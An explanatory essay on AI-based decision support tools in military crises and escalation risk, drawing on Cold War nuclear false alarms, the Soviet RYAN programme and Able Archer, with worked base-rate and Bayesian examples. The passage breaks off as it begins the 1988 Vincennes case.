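# AI decision support in military crises: designing tools for escalation as well as routine operations

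## Decision support tools and what a crisis changes

A decision support system (DSS) is a computer tool that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such tools for decades, for example to pick out aircraft approaching an air-defence site or to work out how far a plane can fly on its remaining fuel. The older tools follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. An AI-based decision support system (AI-DSS) uses machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large bodies of data. Language models belong to this group. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) classifies the tools by whether they organise and describe data already collected, make predictions, or prescribe a course of action. A course of action is one of the options that a staff or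 a tool puts before a commander. Many systems combine these functions.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An AI-DSS leaves the action to its users, who can accept, revise or reject what it offers, as Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini explain in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026). Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Other researchers reject the distinction between weapons and decision support. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a definition of AI weapon systems that includes machine learning used for targeting, advice or decision-making.

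### Four uses

In intelligence work, an AI-DSS looks for patterns that analysts don't have time to find. The US National Security Agency reportedly ran a program called Skynet on metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network. The program scored people by their travel and contacts, and flagged those with high scores as possible couriers for a terrorist group.

Surveillance tools monitor a place or a stream of images. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, which analysts had until then reviewed by eye. By 2019, the Pentagon had more than four million hours of this video. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, grew out of that project.

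For planning, a staff might use an AI decision support system to simulate a move, estimate the opponent's response and rank the alternatives. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues had found few public accounts of these systems at the strategic level. Most reported cases came from lower in the chain of command.

Targeting tools propose what or whom to strike. Israeli forces reportedly used systems named Gospel and Lavender to generate lists of possible bombing targets in Gaza, which officers then reviewed. These accounts come from anonymous sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call, so the details warrant some caution.

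These uses overlap. A score from an intelligence tool can lead to an entry on a target list, and the officer who approves the strike may know little about how the tool produced the score.

### Crisis, escalation and control

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to important interests, a higher chance of war and limited time to respond. *Back to the Brink*, a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, counts over 450 international crises since the First World War, 45 per cent of which involved no violence.

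Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A state may escalate by using a new kind of weapon, opening a new theatre or striking a target it had previously spared. Much of the danger arises because the two sides may perceive the same act differently. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

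Tempo is the rate at which a force moves from observation to decision to action. Officers often describe this sequence with the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A force that completes the loop faster than its enemy hopes to keep the initiative. Political control is the ability of accountable leaders to decide in time, and with an understanding of the facts, whether a conflict widens. A president who promptly signs an order based on a false picture of events lacks political control, despite having the authority to give the order.

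### What differs from routine use

In routine operations, the conditions and data are familiar, the rules are settled, and users have time to check a tool's output. When a tool sorts drone video of the same valley for months, its users have thousands of chances to notice its mistakes. Most of these advantages are lost in a crisis.

In a crisis, the data a system receives differ from the data it was built on, which engineers call distribution shift. Patterns that held before may then fail, often without any visible sign. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) explains that decisions to start a war are especially exposed because each typically involves a new enemy, past examples are few, and old data may not fit the new context. A war contains many decisions to use force but only one to begin it, and even HCSS's century of crises would be a tiny training set by machine learning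 standards. Accuracy in routine work is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform at the start of a confrontation. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues on related grounds that armed forces should look past the model's reliability and judge how well people and machines adapt together under uncertainty.

The opponent also has reasons to deceive. Ordinary distribution shift is unintended, but an adversary can choose inputs that defeat the tool. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have shown that small manipulations can cause errors that no human observer would make. The opponent may also try to deceive the people around the tool. For example, a forged video showing a head of government under arrest could raise public pressure on leaders before anyone has disproved it.

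How far an alarm should be believed also depends on the base rate, which is how common an event is before any new evidence about the case. Consider a hypothetical warning tool that detects 99 per cent of real preparations for attack and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless days. If an opponent prepares an attack on one day in 10,000, about one alarm in 100 is genuine. If a crisis raises that rate to one day in 100, half of the alarms are genuine. But a frightened opponent also disperses aircraft and puts troops on alert, and these defensive steps can look like preparations for attack. If these steps raise the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, only one alarm in 11 is genuine. People who see an alarm cannot be sure which of these three situations they are in.

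Errors also have worse consequences. A false detection in routine surveillance wastes a few hours of an analyst's time, but one in nuclear early warning could contribute to a nuclear launch. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a system with high average accuracy can still make the rare mistake that matters. There is also less time to catch such a mistake, because a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact and every check has to be done within that time.

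Finally, the user changes in a crisis, when the person who acts on the output may be a minister or head of government with training in law or politics and little technical background. Müller and colleagues note that this makes it harder for developers to test an interface, because ordinary methods need many users and there are only a handful at the top of a state, who leave when their term ends. A new defence minister may also first use the tool during the emergency, without the months an analyst can spend learning how it behaves.

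### The argument from tempo to escalation

The worry about AI-DSS in a crisis can be put as four premises:

1. AI-DSS raise tempo.
2. Higher tempo narrows interpretation: competing explanations of the same evidence disappear before anyone takes the decision.
3. Faster action and narrower interpretation together move decisions away from political leaders.
4. Unwanted escalation therefore becomes more likely.

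The claim that these tools raise tempo partly reflects what armed forces want from them. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, argued that AI-enabled systems could speed up commanders' decisions and improve their quality. In the reports from Gaza, one source described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish deadlines that commanders don't choose, such as a missile's flight time, from time pressure that superiors create. They read the targeting case as the second kind, because superiors expected reviewers to keep pace with the machine.

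A fast tempo narrows what people consider for psychological reasons. Under a deadline, people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing, a habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. The first proposal they see also acts as an anchor, so their later judgments stay close to it. It takes more effort to think of an explanation missing from a machine's list than to see the ones on it. One source in the Gaza reports said that he gave each proposed target about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was male. This fits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence should have led to a different judgment. Psychologists have also studied this bias in experiments.

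Political leaders could lose control of decisions without formally giving up their authority. Subordinates may act before leaders have met, or leaders may meet in time but receive only one interpretation of events because staff and their software have already removed the alternatives. Ownership of the tool can also shift influence inside a government. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect the best-funded agencies to build the most capable systems, and a system built by the Defense Department could give the military view more weight in deliberations.

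The last step, to escalation, draws on older thinking about spirals of action and reaction. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age*, an essay from the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that making decisions in less time speeds up these spirals, and that AI leaves even fewer options and even less time to de-escalate. This step assumes that political leaders with more time and information would choose restraint more often than their subordinates. That seems plausible but needs its own evidence, since a leader may want a wider war.

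### Escalation through technical failure

Speed is only one source of trouble. In a 2023 policy brief, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how AI system failures could combine with strategic pressure and human factors, and described three routes to escalation.

Escalation may be accidental, as when a state attacks with AI-enabled means, or interferes with an opponent's AI, and sets off failures that spread further than anyone intended. Inadvertent escalation can start when a system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the question gives decision-makers bad information. For example, a tool might mistake an exercise for mobilisation. If its users trust it and their government fears losing the chance to act first, the government might order a precaution that the other side reads as preparation for war. None of these factors would be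 enough alone. Escalation may also be deliberate. A government that learns someone has compromised one of its AI systems may no longer know whether vital forces will work or survive. If war already looks close, it may decide to escalate while it still can.

CSET finds a dilemma underneath. Leaders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the adversary, and the chance of technical failure then brings in a new uncertainty. The brief offers scenarios, so it establishes how escalation could happen and leaves open how often it would. Its importance for the argument from tempo is that bad information can do harm at any speed. A slow, careful staff with a corrupted tool is still in danger, and a remedy that only slows things down would miss part of the problem. (CSET returned to the subject in 2025, with practical advice for commanders in CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*.)

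### The case that the tools buy time and calm crises

Supporters of AI-DSS start from the same speed and draw the opposite conclusion. If software takes over the slow work of processing sensor data, leaders get a larger share of the minutes available. The claim comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *h* be the time people need for the analysis unaided, *m* the time the tool needs, and *v* the time spent checking its output:

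time gained for leaders = *h* − *m* − *v*

If a tool replaces eight minutes of human analysis with one minute of machine processing and five minutes of checks, leaders gain two minutes. If the checks take nine minutes, leaders lose two. Amoroso and colleagues call the expected time gain in nuclear early warning an illusion, because rare errors, strange errors and opaque reasoning all lengthen the checks. Their objection is serious, but it depends on how long checking takes, which will differ between a missile warning and a supply table. A staff that skips the checks does gain time, but its analysis is less reliable.

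AI tools may slow leaders down. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked technology and regional experts to consider an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed courses of action. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, so it gave them one more opinion to consider. This delay could lose a government the initiative, but it could also leave time to use the tool to question assumptions and find neglected options. The group also saw a risk that people would defer to the AI. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since few junior analysts would want to contradict him. Because the workshop only discussed an imaginary tool, it gives reasons to expect either effect but does not show how often each would occur.

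Better information might also calm a crisis. States misjudge each other partly because they don't know each other's capabilities and resolve, and a tool that reduces this uncertainty could support deterrence. It might also help leaders see how their own moves look to a frightened rival. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an experiment that tested part of this idea. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, which the researchers had scripted to escalate over three rounds. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told the extent of the rival's AI capabilities.

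The groups showed no statistically significant difference in crisis strategy, in the overall pressure they applied or in their estimate of nuclear risk. Players mixed diplomacy with other instruments and looked for ways to slow events down, which lends some support to the assumption that leaders prefer restraint. They also reasoned that a model trained on the past would treat war as rare and would be slow to infer it from signs such as extra reconnaissance flights. The same property could make a tool miss a real attack. After large conventional strikes in the third round, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response, and this difference was statistically significant.

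With 29 players, the games could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. More importantly, the researchers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether players had a decision aid of their own, so the games provide almost no evidence for or against the claims about tempo and narrowing. They do count against the broad view that AI makes every crisis more violent, and they suggest that ignorance about the other side's systems is itself a danger.

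### What evidence would favour each side

Both sides accept that the tools process data quickly, but they disagree about what people do with the time saved and with the advice they get.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tools raise tempo | Forces act sooner after the first report, even with checks included | Checks use up the time saved, or leaders spend it on deliberation |
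| Tempo narrows interpretation | Staffs with a tool drop correct explanations that unaided staffs keep | Staffs with a tool consider more explanations and catch planted errors |
| Decisions move away from political leaders | Subordinates act, or remove options, before leaders understand the facts | Leaders hear of the problem earlier and change or stop the plan |
| Unwanted escalation becomes more likely | Groups with a tool escalate more often on the same ambiguous evidence | Groups with a tool expose false alarms and escalate less often |

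Real crises will seldom allow such clean comparisons. If a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as an imminent attack, nobody can observe what the troops would have done otherwise. Müller and colleagues call such errors nearly impossible to falsify. False alarms that people caught in time are easier to learn from, because the absence of an attack shows that the machine was wrong. Researchers can properly compare people with and without a tool in games and laboratory experiments, but the participants know that no one will die.

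## Cold War warning systems: the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and the Soviet RYAN programme

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers recognised three warnings of nuclear attack as false alarms. The computers behind the warnings followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the officers faced a problem that an AI-DSS would also pose. They had minutes to judge a warning of an extremely rare event and could not see how the computer had produced it. The Soviet RYAN programme, a slower effort from the same years, suggests that an intelligence service can stop considering alternative explanations even without such a deadline.

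NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, collected the American warning data. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars tracked the missile minutes later. Something that imitates a rocket's heat will seldom also produce a radar track. Hart and Goldwater (1980) considered the pairing of satellites and radars critical to the design in their Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

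NORAD sent its results to three other command posts, including the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. When data looked doubtful, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If a threat still seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders. The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president, which nobody had ever convened.

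### NORAD, November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter a detailed account less than two weeks later. In it, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained that a test scenario had entered the live display and the system had automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The staff in Colorado could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

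Officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute because they received data directly from some of the sensors as well as from NORAD. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites were working normally and showed no matching launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles. The officers in the threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, by Brown's account, and saw no need to bring in the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

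The time left depended on where the missiles came from. Intercontinental missiles would still have had more than 20 minutes of their half-hour flight to go. Submarines could fire from much closer. The radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of launches off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). If the submarine missiles had been real, the first might have landed before the officers finished their assessment.

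Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the alarm also reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the forces' alert level. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews on the Great Plains who received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret and soon after the event. Crews may have heard a warning without receiving an order to change their alert status, which would explain part of the disagreement.

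Engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers when a simulated attack appeared on the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but four months of investigation did not explain how the simulation got there. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

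Brown assured Carter that new rules on coordinating tests had ruled out a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days the following March. Staff caught both errors immediately because a general was monitoring each test and, on the second day, all users had known about the test for 72 hours. NORAD later built a separate test site.

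### NORAD, June 1980: a faulty chip

The second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed none. According to the timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC took less than two minutes to send its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes its screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200, and shortly afterwards it listed 220 intercontinental missiles as already landed.

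The episode lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight, and real submarine missiles might have left only minutes to respond. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and SAC stood its crews down.

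The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the officers had rejected the alarm and NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The Pentagon's duty officer had convened a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no attack, but under standing procedure such a conference also prompted the Pacific Command to prepare the aircraft. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. If they could not, an enemy able to insert false data might exploit that weakness.

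Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could contradict SAC but could not see what their system was sending. Engineers installed a software check, then ran the same equipment on 6 June to find the fault. The check missed the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

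The repairs changed how people could check the data. NORAD replaced the filler message, which had the format of an attack warning, with a plain status message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's feed with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

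The best-known story from these alarms may date from June 1980. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second reporting 2,200. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski nearly woke the president to report a number that the duty officers already doubted. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, as does the figure of 2,200, which a chip putting twos in place of zeros could produce. However, Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which fits November.

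Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, but the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are partly about different things, since a premature reaction such as starting engines is still far from launching weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan added that the same faults could have done more harm during a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute with Moscow.

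### Moscow, September 1983: Petrov and the satellite alert

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system had only recently entered service. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Relations with Washington were very poor, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

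Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars, the other half of the Soviet system, showed nothing, but they could only have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. During those minutes he had little to rely on except his expectations.

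Petrov's superiors would have had less than the missiles' flight time to decide, because they also needed to confer and send orders. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* recounts that engineers eventually traced the fault to the satellite Cosmos 1382. UPI (2019) gives the cause as sun glare on high clouds.

Much of this account rests on Petrov's later recollections. He stopped the warning at his own level, but he had no power to launch missiles, and nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a warning that the radars did not support. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is true only if they would have believed it.

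Petrov's reasoning was also weak because it depended on a theory of how the enemy would attack, and an enemy who wanted to kill the leadership first might have fired only a few missiles. The same reasoning would have misled officers in November 1979, when the false alarm showed 1,400 missiles, exactly the kind of attack they expected. Sensor data showed that the alarm was false. Researchers have since recreated Petrov's situation in experiments with volunteers.

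### How far an alarm should move belief

Probability theory gives a rule for how much an alarm should change an officer's mind. Let *A* mean that an attack is under way and *E* mean that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility after the alarm:

*P*(*A* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) / *P*(*E*)

*P*(not *A* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*) / *P*(*E*)

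If we divide the first line by the second, *P*(*E*) cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, *P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | not *A*), is how many times more probable the alarm (*E*) is if an attack (*A*) is under way than if it isn't. An alarm that is equally likely with or without an attack has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

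The Senate report allows a rough estimate of one of these quantities. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats, or about eight a month. None involved an actual attack, so one more such conference was very weak evidence of one. Threat assessment conferences were rarer, with four in those 18 months, so a peaceful month had roughly a one in five chance of at least one.

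The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a real attack would almost certainly lead to a threat assessment conference, so that a conference has a likelihood ratio of about 5, and that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 in a quiet month and 1 in 500 in a tense one. A second, independent sensor confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 1 in 1,000 false alarms. A confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 950, and the absence of one has a ratio of about 1/20.

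| What the officers know | Chance of attack, quiet month | Chance of attack, tense month |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Threat assessment conference called | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Independent sensor silent | about 1 in 400,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Independent sensor confirms | about 5 per cent | about 90 per cent |

The two columns differ only in the officers' starting base rate. That rate comes from people's view of the political situation, so if they overestimate the danger, the final estimate will also be too high.

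A sensor's "high confidence" is also easy to misread. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, described the call to Brzezinski that same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Odom had listened as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and the duty officer decided against raising the alert further. The radar had correctly detected an object, but it was an old rocket body falling out of orbit rather than a missile.

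### When two screens share one fault

The calculation above assumes that the second sensor is independent. Two screens fed by one computer are not, because a single fault can put missiles on both. The second likelihood ratio then has to take the first alarm into account:

*P*(second alarm | *A*, first alarm) / *P*(second alarm | not *A*, first alarm)

Suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sources. The chance of a false confirmation rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10, and the likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 9. In the tense month, the chance of attack after a confirmation is now 9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when the sources were fully independent. Officers who did not know about the shared fault would be far too confident in a confirmation, even though the fault caused only one false alarm in ten.

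In November 1979, NORAD's computers sent the same false attack data to several command centres, so agreement among their screens would not have confirmed an attack. Satellite and radar data exposed the error because some of it reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD. In June 1980, the officers were also lucky that the faulty chip inserted twos at random, because the command posts saw different attacks and the officers became suspicious. A fault that sent the same plausible number to every post would have removed one of their three reasons for doubt.

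When a staff uses several AI tools, how many of them agree therefore matters less than what they have in common. Two models trained on the same data, or given the same false report, may make the same mistake.

### When to act on an alarm

Even a low probability of attack can justify some actions. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm that acting would cause if it isn't. Acting makes sense when

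*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that starting bomber engines for nothing does 1 unit of harm, while leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack does 100,000. Crews should then start their engines when the probability of attack is above about 1 in 100,000. After a threat assessment conference is called, the probability exceeds that threshold even in the quiet month. If the independent sensor then detects nothing, the quiet-month probability falls to 1 in 400,000, and the crews should shut down their engines. In June 1980 SAC likewise started its bombers' engines early and shut them down once the alarm proved false.

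The balance is reversed for a decision to launch missiles. Suppose launching on a false alarm does 1,000,000 units of harm, and waiting through a real attack does only 50,000 units more harm than launching before impact, because submarines at sea could still retaliate. Launching then does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability of a real attack is above about 95 per cent, which even the confirmed alarm in the tense month does not reach.

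Starting a bomber's engines and launching a missile differ largely in whether people can undo them. Starting the engines allows more time for better evidence to arrive, and crews can shut them down when it does. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so evidence that arrives after a launch is useless. The sooner a second sensor is due to report, the stronger the case for waiting. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) made the same distinction for Carter. SAC had to raise the bombers' alert on any missile warning, however improbable, but there was "no chance" of an irretrievable act on ambiguous computer data. Some nuclear states have since made commitments about human control of such decisions.

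Brown also explained that SAC's threshold was so low because its armed bombers, which had been kept in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, waited on the ground by 1980. Crews therefore had to react quickly to every warning. Changes in policy can also lower the bar for irreversible acts. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened after the late 1970s, when US war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still on its way.

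An act that one side can undo may still have lasting effects on the other. Soviet officers who saw American bombers starting their engines could have taken this as a warning of attack. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The cost *F* must therefore account for how a frightened opponent may read a precaution. Needless alerts also do harm at home, and Brown worried in June 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

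### RYAN: narrowing without a deadline

RYAN, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet intelligence effort to detect Western preparations for a surprise attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, said that the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. An order not to miss anything sets a very low threshold for reporting and gives little weight to false alarms.

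The most detailed account of the collection work comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published Moscow's instructions in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1993). Officers were to watch for lights on late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, the movements of senior officials, and activity at blood banks, including the price paid to donors. This last indicator was a mistake, because British blood donors are not paid.

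Most of these signs have innocent causes, such as officials working late over a budget or hospitals appealing for blood after an accident. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports left out the innocent explanations that the officers themselves still believed. The reports increased the alarm in Moscow, which then asked for more.

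Moscow's request for reports weakened them as evidence by lowering their likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a station left to its own judgment would report suspicious late work in 10 per cent of peaceful months and 50 per cent of months before an attack. Its report would have a likelihood ratio of 5. If pressure from Moscow raised these figures to 80 and 90 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and the report would provide almost no evidence of an attack. Reports from other capitals would add little, because the same instructions produced them all.

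RYAN also had a computer model. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described its database of some 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though 70 was a comfortable margin, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

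The model's main flaw was that it measured relative strength, so even a more accurate score would not have shown whether the United States intended to attack. Its users treated Soviet weakness as a sign that an attack was more likely, but the United States did not attack in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

During the American false alarms, people under extreme time pressure kept considering a competing explanation because they had sensor data that was independent of the faulty display. RYAN officers had months, but by Gordievsky's account they passed on only one explanation. High tempo may well worsen this narrowing to a single explanation, but these cases suggest that the sources people can consult, and what their superiors reward, can matter more than how fast they have to work.

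### How close did Able Archer come to war?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union reacted more strongly than usual. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, later recalled that Soviet flights had been halted for a week when, on 9 November, photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reproduces part of his account. Perroots did not recommend raising the American alert. The advisory board considered this fortunate, since he had acted on instinct, without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

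Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected this view in 1990 and wrote that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported this finding when the board's report was released. The National Security Archive argues from Soviet documents that senior figures in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of military exercises.

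By contrast, the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the near-war is largely a myth. He draws on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was far from operational when Able Archer took place, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

The disagreement is partly about what the evidence can show. Documents that record a general fear of attack do not establish that leaders expected one that week. The armed fighters do not settle the matter either, because under the rule for reversible acts, a commander who put the chance of attack at one in a thousand could still sensibly arm some aircraft. There is good evidence that some Soviet officials were seriously anxious, but only weak evidence that Moscow was close to launching its own weapons.

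Miles's claim that the full RYAN system came later is compatible with Gordievsky's account of distorted collection, because Moscow had been asking for alarming reports since 1981. But Miles's findings weaken any claim that the distorted reports drove Soviet decisions in 1983. If Warsaw Pact officers could watch the exercise directly and recognise it as one, they had a source that did not depend on RYAN's indicators, much as SAC had sensor lines that did not pass through NORAD.

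## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the decision aid the US Navy built afterwards

During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers rejected faulty data on their screens. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the radar of the US cruiser Vincennes correctly tracked a climbing airliner, but the captain and his advisers believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

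The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare people's memories with the data second by second. The recordings did not cover the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers, so nobody knows for certain what they looked at. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty with comments from General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three belonged to the chain of command they were judging, so their views on blame call for much more caution than the recorded data.

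### The surface fight

The US Navy had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark, whose captain had not fired at it. Under new rules issued after the attack, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and US intelligence warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

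On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on a group of the boats, and the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 06:50 one of its two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fought the battle.

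### Seven minutes

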